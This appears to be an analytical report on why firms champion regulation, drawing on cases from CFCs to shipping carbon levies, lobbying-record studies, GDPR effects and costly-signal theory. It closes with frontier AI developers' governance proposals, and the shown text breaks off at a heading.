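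Dominguez told the meeting that the outline "is not agreed text" (The Shipping Tribune's *IMO moves towards convergence on new rules to cut ship emissions*). Talks resume in spring 2027. If governments agree, the rules would take effect in 2029 and ships would have to comply from 2030.

### Which shipowners stood by it

The Danish shipping company Maersk welcomed the framework in April 2025 as "an important step", according to gCaptain. Maersk had already ordered ships that can run on methanol, so it stood to gain from a charge on competitors with conventional fleets. Maersk made this statement six months before governments postponed adoption, so we can't infer from it how firmly the company would support the framework against American opposition.

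ICS kept calling for a global measure after that opposition emerged. On the last day of the December 2026 meeting, its secretary-general, Thomas Kazakos, said he was disappointed that governments had not reached agreement. He asked for a "fit for purpose framework", in force by 2029 if practicable, and repeated that it must replace unilateral carbon charges (Ship & Bunker's *ICS Expresses Disappointment Over Lack of Deal on Net-Zero Framework* (2026)). This commits ICS to a single global rule but not to the text of April 2025, so a much weaker version could satisfy it. Some ICS members may also disagree with the association's public position.

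Orders for new ships may be better evidence of what owners expect, because they cost money. Dominguez noted that owners were still ordering many dual-fuel vessels, which can burn a cleaner fuel as well as a conventional one, though some were also ordering conventional ships. But a dual-fuel ship is partly a hedge, since its owner can keep burning oil if the rules never take effect. Biofuels made up only 1.2% of the fuel that ships reported using in 2025.

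### Motives, beneficiaries and emissions

The six oil companies probably wanted wider carbon pricing, at a price they found tolerable. It would have imposed the costs they faced in Europe on their competitors and helped gas compete with coal, and they said much of this themselves. It is much less clear whether they would have accepted a price high enough to shrink their own sales. No global carbon price followed, so the letter produced no obvious winners and had no measurable effect on emissions. BP and the other refiners gained most clearly, by avoiding the Washington fee.

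Shipowners mainly wanted one set of rules and enough certainty to order ships that may sail for 25 years. The delay to the framework helps owners of conventional fleets, because the framework would have favoured owners of cleaner ships. The average carbon intensity of international shipping fell 33.1% between 2008 and 2025 without a global carbon price. Total emissions can still rise while intensity falls, if ships carry more cargo.

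The 2015 letter named no price, so a company that wanted a carbon price of $10 and one that wanted $100 could both have signed it. ICS had to put a price in its proposal, so anyone could see that it was a fifth of the EU's. BP's opposition in Washington was also informative, because BP was responding to a particular bill and had to say which exemptions it objected to.

A company can support carbon pricing in general and find fault with every actual bill, so even its position on a specific text leaves some ambiguity. A campaigner for the Washington fee complained that oil companies had been waiting three decades for "a plan that they love". It helps to check whether the company proposes an alternative and supports that alternative when it might pass. ICS offered a price and then compromise wording during the negotiations, while BP began advertising for an alternative more than a year after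 it had helped defeat the fee.

The risk of proposing regulation also depends on the power of the body that receives the proposal. When ICS asked for a levy in 2024, a two-thirds vote at the IMO could have made its members pay within a few years. The oil companies took no such risk when they wrote to the UN's climate secretariat. By December 2026, American opposition had made a strict shipping rule much less likely, so supporting one in principle had become less risky for ICS too.

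## What lobbying records across many firms show

The oil companies and shipowners, like the champions in the earlier cases, attract attention because companies seldom ask for rules that bind them. Studying only such companies can mislead. Suppose a new rule would help 40 of 100 large firms, but only 5 of those 40 campaign for it. A historian who studies only those 5 will find that they all profited and may conclude that profit explains their support, even though the other 35 also stood to profit and did not campaign.

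Firms that oppose a rule or say nothing about it rarely become case studies, and the silent ones are not always indifferent. Neretina, a researcher at the University of Southern California's business school, studied why companies often stay quiet when other firms' lobbying hurts them. One reason is that the quiet companies represent too few votes to matter to politicians. Another is that firms that lobby on their own have captured the trade associations that might speak for the rest.

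Anyone who lobbies the US Congress for a client must file regular reports listing the bills involved. Researchers can use these reports to compare thousands of firms, including those that fought a rule.

### Which firms back stricter rules

Firms do not have to state in their lobbying reports which side they took. Macedoni and Weinberger (2024), in *Lobbying for Regulations*, tried to infer it from the text. They started with 2.28 million reports filed between 1999 and 2020 and kept those from publicly traded companies that mentioned any of 12 kinds of regulation, such as environmental law or food safety. That left 127,850 reports. The draft lists 9,713 firms, but it probably counts a company again for each year it lobbied, since that total implies only 13 reports per firm over 22 years, while the average firm filed about 10 a year.

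Macedoni and Weinberger read 3,086 lobbying reports themselves because searching for words such as "support" can misidentify a firm's position. One company wrote "support" next to a resolution to block a federal finding on greenhouse gases, so it wanted weaker regulation. They found 1,434 reports that favoured stricter rules, 387 that opposed them and 1,265 that were unclear. They then used these reports to train two statistical models, which matched the human reading 81% and 86% of the time, and applied the models to the remaining reports.

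Macedoni and Weinberger find that larger firms were more likely to support stricter rules in both the 2024 draft and the 2026 revision of their paper, but the estimated difference is far larger in the revision. In the draft, a firm with ten times the sales of another in the same sector and year was only about 0.3 percentage points more likely to support stricter rules. In the revision, which covers over 20,000 reports, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of sales raises the likelihood by 12 percentage points.

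Part of the gap may come from how capital (factories and equipment) is treated. The 12-point figure compares firms with similar amounts of capital. Large firms tend to own more capital, and capital-heavy firms tend to oppose regulation, so ignoring capital hides some of the effect of size. Classification also matters, because about 97% of the reports that the 2024 models could classify supported stricter rules, compared with 79% of those that people had read. With so little opposition on record, there was hardly any difference between firms for size to explain. The direction of the result therefore looks more reliable than the 12-point estimate.

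The "small" firms in this sample are also not very small. The sample consists of publicly traded companies that lobby in Washington, with average sales of about $19 billion a year, and it leaves out start-ups and family businesses.

### Fixed costs as the explanation

Macedoni and Weinberger argue that large firms back strict rules because fixed compliance costs drive out smaller competitors. In the simplest version of their model, a rule that adds the same fixed cost to every firm leaves the industry's total profit unchanged but moves some of it from small firms to large ones. Firms with above-average sales gain, and they are usually a minority because a few very large firms pull the average up. If the average firm sells five times as much as the smallest, only about 13% of firms gain. No firm in the model has a reason to lobby for a rule that only raises the cost of each unit.

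In their 2024 draft, Macedoni and Weinberger count the federal paperwork rules that apply to each industry and treat a high count as a sign of high fixed costs. They do not sort rules by the kind of cost each imposes, which a proper test of the theory would require. Firm size predicted support more strongly in industries with more paperwork rules and in those where a few firms dominate. This fits the theory, but heavily regulated industries also differ in other ways. For example, their large firms may already comply with most of what a new rule would require.

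Some of the 12 kinds of regulation also fit the theory badly. Stricter patent and copyright rules, for example, often give large companies new rights instead of new costs, as the TRIPS agreement did for drug and software companies.

Macedoni and Weinberger (2026) find that firms with heavy debts and equipment that is hard to repurpose tend to oppose regulation. In the draft, the link between firm size and support for regulation came from information and trade companies, not manufacturers. Many of the historical champions of regulation were manufacturers, so this evidence explains their support less well than it first seems to.

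The revision tests three other explanations: that large firms support rules to shape them, to advertise their own quality or to improve their reputation. It uses lobbying budgets, research spending and ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct as proxies for these motives, and the link between size and support remains. But a good rating is a poor measure of how much a company wants a better reputation. Philip Morris supported regulation partly because its reputation was terrible, and a test like this could easily miss that motive. Size helps predict which firms will support a rule, but it doesn't explain why a particular firm did.

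### What companies leave out of their reports

The results depend heavily on what companies choose to write down, as ExxonMobil's reports show. Macedoni and Weinberger found that the company favoured stricter regulation in every report where they could determine its position. Yet its own lobbyist called its support for a carbon tax a "talking point". If a firm states its support clearly but describes its opposition vaguely, the vague reports drop out of the analysis.

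Macedoni and Weinberger found that larger firms were slightly less likely to reveal a position. That is reassuring about which firms are in the sample, but it doesn't show that those firms were equally open about support and opposition. If large firms are better at publicising the rules they like, public relations explains some of the apparent effect of size.

A second study of the same kind of records found no such pattern. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Interest Group Positions on Legislation*, classified 279,104 positions that 12,032 groups took on 42,475 bills between 2009 and 2022. Among publicly traded firms, those at the 90th percentile of employment were 19.5 percentage points more likely to lobby than those at the 10th. Among firms that did lobby, the larger ones devoted 4.5 percentage points more of their activity to monitoring bills, and the smaller ones devoted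 slightly more to opposing or amending them. The share devoted to supporting bills did not differ significantly.

The two studies do not quite contradict each other. Kim and colleagues count support for any bill, including tax cuts and deregulation. A company that backed a 2012 bill to loosen rules on the coal industry would count as a supporter by their method and as an opponent of regulation by Macedoni and Weinberger's. Kim and colleagues' result is still a useful corrective, because it shows that large firms differ from others most in how much they monitor legislation.

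Much corporate influence does not appear in these records. Companies also send agencies comment letters on proposed rules, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Corporate Lobbying Can Undermine Governance Rulemaking* (2025) describes. *Lawyers as Lobbyists* estimates that unregistered advocates who worked on the implementation of the 2010 American banking reforms may have outnumbered registered ones by more than half. Hall and Sun (2026), in *Investing in Political Expertise*, used job listings to identify companies' internal policy staff and estimated that these teams were very roughly 13 times the size of the companies' lobbying teams.

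### Firms whose rivals would pay more

A large firm may gain from regulation even if its compliance cost is the same as a small firm's. Amanda Kennard, the political scientist whose argument fits gas producers competing with coal, instead looks at firms whose compliance costs differ. In 2004 the Colorado utility Xcel Energy opposed a state requirement to use more renewable power. It then discovered that the rule burdened competitors with older gas plants much more than it burdened Xcel, and in 2007 it joined the campaign for a stricter requirement.

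In Kennard's 2020 model, two firms sell the same product, and a climate rule that raises both firms' costs benefits one of them only if its cost rises by less than half as much as its rival's. Suppose the rule adds $1 to the cost of each unit firm A makes and $3 to firm B's. The price rises by a third of the combined increase, or $1.33, so A earns 33 cents more on each unit and also sells more. If B's cost had risen by only $1.50, the price would have risen by 83 cents, and A would have earned 17 cents less on each unit.

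A firm is less likely to gain from a rule that raises its costs if its foreign competitors are exempt. With four firms in the market, two of them abroad and exempt, a domestic firm gains only if its cost increase is less than a quarter of its domestic rival's. If the rule binds all four, the firm gains as long as its cost increase is less than three-quarters of its rivals' average increase. A company can therefore gain from an international rule even if it would lose from a national one.

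Kennard tested the basic argument on a 2009 bill to cap American carbon emissions, which passed the House of Representatives but never became law. The data covered 8,216 publicly traded firms in 276 industries, including firms that did not lobby. A firm counted as a supporter if it reported lobbying and publicly endorsed the bill. To estimate how much the bill would cost a firm's competitors, Kennard measured how many of them were in areas that relied heavily on coal power or had coal reserves.

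Firms with more exposed competitors were more likely to support the bill. An increase of one standard deviation in either measure, a fairly large difference between firms, was associated with a probability of support about 70% higher than the average. If 1% of firms supported the bill, for example, that would be a rise to 1.7%, so most firms with vulnerable competitors still did not campaign for it. The result is a correlation, and location is a rough guide to costs. Kennard's tests of how foreign competition changed the pattern were inconclusive, so the argument about international rules rests mainly on the model.

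### Innovative firms and chemical treaties

Moehlecke (2021) studies treaties directly in *Global regulatory agreements and corporations*, an early conference draft. Moehlecke argues that innovative firms speed up global rules that force customers to replace old products with newer, more profitable ones, much as limits on CFCs created a market for DuPont's substitutes.

The draft compares three treaties on hazardous chemicals. The Basel Convention of 1989 (unrelated to the banking accord) covers waste. The Rotterdam Convention of 1998 requires exporters to obtain a country's informed consent before sending it certain chemicals. Only the Stockholm Convention of 2001 bans or restricts production and use, so it offers chemical companies the best chance to sell replacements. Governments signed and ratified it fastest. Among 190 countries, those with more chemical patents relative to the size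 of their economy were more likely to join the treaties.

Three treaties are too few to be conclusive. Stockholm came last, when many governments already had officials and laws to deal with hazardous chemicals, and that alone could have sped up ratification. The United States, home to several of the most innovative chemical companies, had not ratified any of the three when Moehlecke wrote.

Moehlecke also read American companies' filings to investors, in which firms with many patents tended to describe the Stockholm Convention as an opportunity, while less innovative firms overwhelmingly called it a risk. These filings show which firms expected to gain, but a company can expect to gain from a treaty without lobbying for it. Research on climate policy comes closer to linking innovation with support. According to HKU Business School's *Corporate Climate Lobbying*, firms with green patents tend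 to support climate rules, and University of Zurich's *Corporate Climate Lobbying* reports that firms with higher emissions spend more opposing them.

### Large firms after Europe's data protection law

All these explanations assume that costly rules favour some firms over others. Macedoni and Weinberger find that when regulation of an industry increases, more businesses close, and that small firms account for all the additional closures. They acknowledge that this does not prove regulation caused the closures.

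Researchers can study the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) more closely because it took effect on a single day, 25 May 2018. Websites use outside vendors to place advertisements, measure audiences and host videos, and many of these vendors collect personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, repeatedly visited more than 27,000 websites during 2018 and recorded which vendors each used.

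| Change from before the GDPR | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of all vendors | −15% | Back to the earlier level |
| Concentration among all vendors | +17% | Back to the earlier level |
| Use of advertising vendors | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration among advertising vendors | +25.3% | +6.3% |

The concentration figures are proportional changes in an index, not points of market share. Websites used fewer vendors but tended to keep the largest, and Google and Facebook accounted for much of the increase in concentration. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, which followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months, similarly found that Google gained market share while most vendors lost it. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness*, a 2023 review, concludes that small and medium-sized firms are increasingly at a disadvantage, though it relies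 partly on the study by Johnson and colleagues.

Outside advertising, the advantage to large vendors faded within months. Weak enforcement may be one reason, since regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. Websites may have dropped small vendors as a precaution and brought them back once the risk looked low. Even where Google and Facebook gained, this is not evidence that they wanted the law, and American technology firms had worried about its cost beforehand.

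The GDPR still provided some privacy protection despite the rebound. Websites had been adding vendors for years, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group to show how many they would have added without the law. Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, compared 294 publishers, some subject to the GDPR and some not, until December 2019. Both groups increased their use of trackers, the software that collects data on visitors, but those subject to the GDPR ended up with about four fewer than they would have had without it, a reduction of 14.79%. The law reduced trackers that collect and share personal data the most, and had little effect on advertising trackers. The true reduction may be larger, because some websites outside the EU also cut their use of vendors.

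Phone apps changed much less. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found that trackers were distributed across apps in Britain's Google Play store roughly as they had been before the law, and that the share of apps with no trackers fell from 11.6% to 8.6%. Even on websites, a count of trackers cannot show whether the GDPR was worth its costs, because that depends on how much people value the added privacy and on what websites and smaller vendors lost.

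## Signals that help tell the motives apart

To judge why a firm supports a rule, an outsider has to look at how the firm behaves before, during and after its campaign, and the historical cases suggest what to look for. The table lists Basel II separately from the 1988 accord, and Philip Morris's marketing code separately from the American tobacco law, because the champions wanted different things each time.

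| Champion and rule | What prompted support | What it asked for | Who paid | Who gained | Did the danger fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont, CFC limits | Threat of strict American rules, then new ozone measurements | International limits, later a phase-out | Customers and small producers | Large producers with substitutes | Yes, greatly |
| American banks, 1988 Basel Accord | Congress wanted banks to hold more capital | Equal treatment with foreign banks | Banks short of capital, later mainly Japanese ones | No clear winner | At first, until banks found ways around the rules |
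| Large banks, Basel II | Cost of the 1988 rules | Use of their own risk models | Smaller banks, which could not use the models | The largest banks | No |
| American exporters, bribery convention | A ban that bound only Americans | The same ban for foreign rivals | Foreign exporters whose governments enforced it | American exporters, and some firms outside the treaty | Modestly, where governments enforced it |
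| Chemical manufacturers, weapons ban | Damaged reputation and an expected treaty | A ban with inspections of civilian plants | Chemical companies, including the champions | Exporters that kept their markets | Yes for declared stockpiles, unclear for civilian plants |
| Tobacco companies, marketing code | Talks on a WHO treaty | Voluntary standards | Almost nobody | Nobody, since the treaty went ahead | No sign of it |
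| Philip Morris, American tobacco law | Poor reputation and a belief that regulation was inevitable | Federal regulation on tolerable terms | All manufacturers, especially newcomers | Philip Morris, in part | Probably, but the law's share is unclear |
| Oil companies, carbon pricing | Carbon costs in Europe | Carbon pricing, with no price named | Nobody | Nobody | No effect |
| Shipowners, carbon levy | A net-zero goal and regional charges | A global levy, starting at $20 a tonne | Nobody so far | Owners of conventional ships, from the delay | No effect yet |

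Every champion in the table was already under some kind of pressure, so pressure alone does not distinguish one motive from another. Profit does not either, because DuPont expected to profit from limits that worked, while large banks expected to profit from a rule that weakened protection. The danger decreased most clearly for CFCs and chemical weapons, where the champions could do without the product.

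### Why a cost can carry information

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how an employer can tell productive applicants from unproductive ones before hiring them. Both kinds will say they are productive, so the employer looks at their education. In Spence's example, a productive worker is worth 2 to the employer and an unproductive one is worth 1. The effort and money needed for a unit of education total 0.5 for the productive worker and 1 for the unproductive worker.

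Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A productive worker gains by spending 0.75 on education to earn an extra 1. An unproductive worker would have to spend 1.5, so only productive workers study. The employer can then tell the two types of worker apart, even if the education taught them nothing.

The difference in cost between the two kinds of worker matters more than how high the cost is. If education cost both the same, either both would get it or neither would, and the employer couldn't use it to tell them apart. Economists call an act a costly signal when it reveals something about the sender because a different kind of sender would find it too costly.

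The same reasoning applies to companies. Suppose a reputation for caring about safety is worth $10 million to a chemical company. Opening its plants to inspectors costs $4 million if the plants are safe and $15 million if they are not, because unsafe plants would need repairs. Only a company with safe plants gains by inviting inspectors. A speech about safety costs either kind of company almost nothing, so both will give one. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026) makes the same distinction for environmental claims. Refitting a factory is a costly signal, while publishing a net-zero pledge or endorsing a voluntary framework is "cheap talk", a message that costs the sender nothing.

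Spence also distinguishes signals, which job applicants can change, from "indices", which they can't. A firm's size and the location of its rivals are close to indices. An outsider can use them to judge how much the firm stands to gain from regulation, and so how sceptical to be before the firm acts.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied these ideas to AI policy in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report for CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. They define costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a political, reputational or financial price if it backs down. That price meets Spence's condition if an insincere sender is more likely to back down and people notice when it does. The report describes four kinds of signal, which also occur in the historical cases:

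| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example in AI policy | Historical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If it breaks a public commitment | A public commitment to test AI models | DuPont's promise to stop making CFCs if scientists proved them harmful |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Investment in testing facilities | Trial inspections at chemical plants before the weapons treaty |
| Instalment costs | Later, over time | Continuing verification of AI systems | Regular declarations and inspections under that treaty |
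| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can recover some of the money | Investment in AI models that people can interpret more easily | DuPont's research on substitutes, which later sales could repay |

CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that not all signals are intentional. An unintended signal can be especially informative because nobody designed it to impress an audience. For example, Shell did not intend its payments to a trade association as a signal to voters about its support for carbon pricing.

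### How far a signal should move an estimate

As an invented example, suppose that 60% of the firms that champion regulation mainly to reduce a danger would open their plants to inspectors before any law required it, compared with 20% of those with other main motives. The first group is then three times as likely to do this, so opening plants early helps tell the motives apart. If 90% of both groups would give a speech calling for regulation, giving one would not help distinguish them.

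| | Mainly want risk reduction | Mainly want something else | Share that mainly want risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All champions | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Open their plants | 18 | 14 | 56% |
| Keep their plants closed | 12 | 56 | 18% |
| Give a speech | 27 | 63 | 30% |

An observer who sees a firm open its plants should raise the estimate from 30% to 56%, since 14 of the 32 firms that did so had another main motive. The speech should not change the estimate, however moving it is. If a firm keeps its plants closed despite a real opportunity to open them, the estimate should fall to 18%.

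A second act that the first group is also three times as likely to take would raise the estimate to 79%, but only if the two acts are independent evidence, and often they are not. A firm that already meets a strict rule at home may find it easy to open its plants, publish its test results and support a treaty, and all three would reflect the same home rule. The estimate also depends on the starting figure. An observer who began at 10% would reach only 25% after the first act.

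Seven signals follow from the cases. None is conclusive, and for most of them at least one case points the other way.

### 1. The firm supports the rule before its own government threatens one

A company facing a strict bill at home may support an international rule only because it is milder. That explanation is less plausible if the company asked for the rule before any such threat. The Chemical Manufacturers Association backed a ban on chemical weapons in 1978, and the Office of Technology Assessment does not list a threatened American law among the association's reasons.

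In a September 1986 statement, DuPont called for international limits on CFCs and asked that any further American regulation be consistent with international agreements. It also wanted the EPA to work out its position with a committee that included CFC producers and users. DuPont would have had little reason to make these two requests about American policy if it saw no prospect of American rules.

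Dates can mislead, however, because outsiders can look up when a legislator introduced a bill but rarely know when a company began to expect one. Philip Morris, for example, began asking for federal regulation just after winning in the Supreme Court, but it still expected regulation eventually.

### 2. The rule costs the champion as much as its rivals

An outsider can apply this test by comparing the extra costs each firm will bear under the rule, relative to its sales. The bribery convention fails the test because it added almost nothing to American exporters' existing duties.

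One signal is whether a rule's burden falls on the firms that championed it. Basel II fails this test because it favoured banks that could afford advanced models. The chemical weapons treaty comes closer to passing, because members of the association that championed it owned most of the sites that faced both reporting and inspection.

A good rule sometimes works by burdening some firms more than others. A carbon price should cost a coal plant more than a gas plant, because coal emits more. DuPont wrote in 1986 that neither the market nor regulation had given companies enough reason to sell CFC substitutes, and that with the right incentives substitutes could be available in volume in about five years. Limits on CFCs supplied that incentive and favoured companies able to make the substitutes. Unequal costs are more suspicious when they have little to do with the danger, as when paperwork costs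 a small, safe firm more per unit than a large, dangerous one.

### 3. The firm backs an enforceable text before a body that can adopt it

The shipowners' levy proposal passes this test better than the oil companies' letter, which specified no price and went to officials who had no power to tax.

DuPont's 1986 statement falls between the two. The company endorsed a protocol under the Vienna Convention, the UN framework treaty on the ozone layer, but did not say how much CFC production the protocol should allow. It could therefore support the negotiations while arguing that no immediate cut was necessary.

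A specific proposal is good evidence that a firm wants the rule it describes, but the rule may still be a bad one, so the next step is to read it. The large banks' association gave the Basel Committee detailed proposals that the committee was able to act on, but the banks wanted to hold less capital.

Another signal is what a champion of regulation will accept as a substitute. In the 2026 shipping talks, the United States rejected any global carbon levy and proposed a voluntary reward scheme whose eligible fuels included liquefied natural gas, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026). If the shipowners' association accepted such a scheme instead of a mandatory charge, its earlier support for a levy would look much less serious.

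### 4. The firm takes the same position everywhere

A firm that wants a rule can be expected to tell legislators so as well as journalists, and not to pay others to fight it. Philip Morris claimed to be sympathetic to a tobacco treaty while privately looking for opponents of it, and Shell indirectly helped pay for the campaign against Washington's carbon fee.

Different statements to different audiences can still be consistent. DuPont, for example, could sincerely oppose unilateral American limits on CFCs while supporting international ones.

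Membership of a trade association is also an ambiguous signal, because associations speak for members who disagree with each other. A firm can make its own position clear by dissenting in public, as DuPont did in 1980 when it backed the law on hazardous waste sites, which its own association opposed.

Outsiders can check campaign donations and lobbying reports, but they seldom see what executives tell one another. If a company's internal papers have stayed private, the lack of any known conflict between them and its public statements is only weak evidence of sincerity.

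### 5. The firm accepts costs before the rule binds it

Occidental refused to supply an ingredient for nerve gas, and DuPont decided in 1988 to stop making CFCs. Both decisions meant giving up sales that the law still allowed.

A cost helps reveal a firm's motive only if it is large enough to matter to the firm. The German company Hoechst was the first to stop making CFCs, but Falkner reports that CFCs provided only about 0.5% of its annual turnover of around 40 billion Deutschmarks. Hoechst could easily do without that revenue, and it was already moving from cheap bulk chemicals to more profitable specialised ones.

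Spending is weaker evidence of a firm's motives if it would be a good investment anyway. DuPont spent heavily on CFC substitutes, but a company interested only in profit would have done the same once it expected limits on CFCs. A useful test is whether the firm would regret the expense if the rule never arrived. DuPont would have regretted much of its spending, which suggests that it was confident the limits were coming but is little evidence of why it wanted them.

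### 6. The rule contains no favours for the champion

Three kinds of favour recur in the cases: exemptions for existing products, industry control over the regulator, and clauses that override stricter rules elsewhere. The American tobacco law exempted products already on the market from advance approval, and Philip Morris fought to keep an older law that stopped states from regulating cigarette advertising. By contrast, the chemical companies' proposal for wider inspections included no exemption for their own plants.

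The Montreal Protocol would fail a strict version of this test. It left out HCFCs, and in early 1989 the EPA assured American industry that it would try to protect the most widely used HCFC in the next round of talks. Industry experts also sat on the UN's advisory panel. Yet the treaty worked, partly because governments kept the final decision. Falkner notes that the panel could only advise, and that its members were supposed to act as technical experts rather than company representatives.

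Regulators often need an industry's knowledge, and some exemptions let a rule take effect sooner. A favour is less worrying if it has an end date and someone outside the industry can remove it. Governments later set deadlines for HCFCs, but the American tobacco law's exemption for older products had none. An override is easier to defend if the new rule is at least as strict as the rules it replaces.

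### 7. The firm keeps its support when the rule gets stricter

A firm that championed regulation only to get a mild rule will probably resist when governments tighten it, as the large banks did with Basel III. Falkner says firms often try to obstruct international rules in their home countries after they are agreed, but CFC producers helped to implement the Montreal Protocol, and DuPont eventually pressed for a faster phase-out.

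DuPont was less supportive of regulating its newer products. When Congress considered limits on HCFCs in 1990, the company argued that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment in substitutes, according to Maxwell and Briscoe. A year later it accepted limits on the most harmful HCFCs but kept defending others, including one with less than 2% of the ozone-destroying potential of a common CFC. That defence had some scientific merit, but DuPont also had a commercial interest in making it.

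The best test is therefore whether the champion supports a stricter rule on something it still needs. It gives up much less by supporting tighter limits on a product it is abandoning. A sincere firm may still object to a badly designed revision, so its reasons and the alternatives it offers matter. Because this signal usually appears years after the original decision, it is more useful for judging a champion's later proposals than its first one.

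### What the signals cannot settle

Nine episodes are too few to establish how much weight each signal deserves. They cover a handful of industries, and most of the champions were American. With seven signals drawn from so few episodes, some may be coincidences. The chemical manufacturers do well on most of the signals, but this is weak evidence for the list because their case helped to suggest it. A proper test would apply the list to champions whose cases were not used to draw it up, and would include firms that opposed similar rules or stayed silent.

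Hindsight makes the signals look clearer than they were. DuPont said in 1986 that it still saw no immediate danger in current emissions and that answering the main scientific questions could take decades. A reader at the time could not have known that the company would announce a phase-out 18 months later, and might reasonably have dismissed the statement as a delaying tactic.

The probability example also depends on each firm having one main motive. DuPont acted on several at once, and its scientists and its chairman did not always reach the same conclusion at the same time. For a company like that, an estimate of 56% may be less useful than a judgement about which motive it will follow when they conflict.

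Signals can also become less reliable as motives and circumstances change. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It notes that a government's aims may change after it sends a signal, and that consequences that restrain it today may seem trivial once it has much more power. Similarly, a company's new executives may not feel bound by a predecessor's promise, and a fine that would hurt a small company may mean little after it has grown tenfold.

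Firms can also learn which acts impress people. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) examines how easily a company could send a signal without doing what it implies, and how the signal's meaning might change once companies have an incentive to send it. In the example above, suppose the share of other firms that open their plants rises from 20% to 40% because they have found a way to show inspectors only the safe parts. Seeing a firm open its plants then raises the estimate to only 39%. If the share reaches 60%, an observer learns nothing from the act.

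A signal separates the two kinds of sender only if it costs an imitator at least as much as the imitator would gain from being believed. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models how AI assistance can lower that cost until both kinds send the same signal. This is a greater problem for written signals, such as a detailed safety policy, than for actions such as closing a production line or giving up a sale.

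Making companies spend money merely to prove their sincerity could also waste resources. In Spence's example, if half the workers are productive and nobody studies, the employer pays everyone the average of 1.5. With the education requirement, productive workers end up with 1.25 after their costs and the others with 1, so everyone is worse off. A government would do better to require spending that also reduces the danger, such as on inspections or safer equipment.

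Finally, knowing why a firm supports a rule is not enough to tell whether the rule is good. Governments deciding whether to sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987 could judge its limits on CFCs without knowing why DuPont supported it. DuPont's motives were more useful for predicting which exemptions it would later ask for and which substitutes it would defend.

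## What frontier AI developers have proposed

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have been asking for international oversight since at least 2023. That May, Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for AI that far exceeds human abilities. The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that governments do not divert material to weapons. The AI agency would oversee only projects above some threshold of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, restrict how developers released them and require audits. Altman and his colleagues did not say where the threshold should be or what would happen if a country refused to join.

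The 2026 proposals are more detailed, but most of the detail is about national law. Developers describe the international part more loosely and disagree about whether anyone should be able to stop a company from releasing a model.

### OpenAI's June blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) is a plan for American law with a few paragraphs on other countries. Large developers would have to test their models for severe risks, publish their safety policies, hire an independent auditor every year and report serious incidents. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that already tests some models by agreement with their developers, would eventually evaluate the most capable models before public release.

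CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Once these rules took effect, federal law would override state laws on the same risks, including those of California, New York and Illinois. OpenAI wants Congress to build on what those three laws have in common.

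Much of OpenAI's plan concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. In the full form of this process, AI systems would design each new generation without people. Developers would report their progress towards this to CAISI, and independent assessors would periodically check the figures. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there is no agreed way to measure such progress. OpenAI would leave it to CAISI to develop one.

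Under OpenAI's proposal, democratic countries would adopt compatible rules, share information and coordinate their response to serious incidents. OpenAI suggests that the existing network of national AI safety institutes could develop common testing methods and might later help governments judge whether others were applying agreed safeguards. It does not specify whether the institutes could inspect a foreign developer or what would happen if they found a violation. OpenAI also asks for tighter controls on chip exports and a ban on federal agencies using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation.

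The next day OpenAI (2026) published a broader policy agenda, in which it suggested that policymakers begin to consider "international governance bodies" to coordinate on risks, safeguards and security incidents. It listed this among more ambitious ideas for the future and did not specify the bodies' members or powers. OpenAI's leaders had imagined an international authority in 2023 that could restrict the release of a model, but in June 2026 the company did not want even the US government to have that power.

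### Anthropic's stronger regulator

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the main policy statements of five developers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed a new American agency that could test frontier models and block any that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Of the five, its plan had the most detailed rules for keeping assessors independent, including assigning them at random so that a developer could not pick a lenient one. Under the plan, federal law would override state law only if it was at least as strict as Anthropic's proposal.

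Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on national policy in June. He welcomed governments' growing interest in AI but thought their early measures were "at least a year out of step" with the technology. He also wanted democracies to form a coalition that would share supply chains and deny adversaries access to them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic has argued elsewhere that democracies must lead in AI and can then shape the rules that govern it.

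Anthropic was nevertheless interested in agreements with rivals. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, published in June, describes it as urging competitors to pursue "an unprecedented regime of AI arms control". Pielemeier and colleagues found two specific ideas in Anthropic's statements. One is a global standards body that could control when developers pause or slow model releases. The other is a treaty with China to slow recursive self-improvement, modelled on SALT, the American-Soviet arms talks that began in 1969.

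Compliance would be harder to verify than it was under SALT, which limited missile launchers that each side could count by satellite. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not whether its computers are serving customers or training a more capable model. Inspectors would need access to the site or some technical way to monitor the chips.

### Employees and executives call for a slower pace

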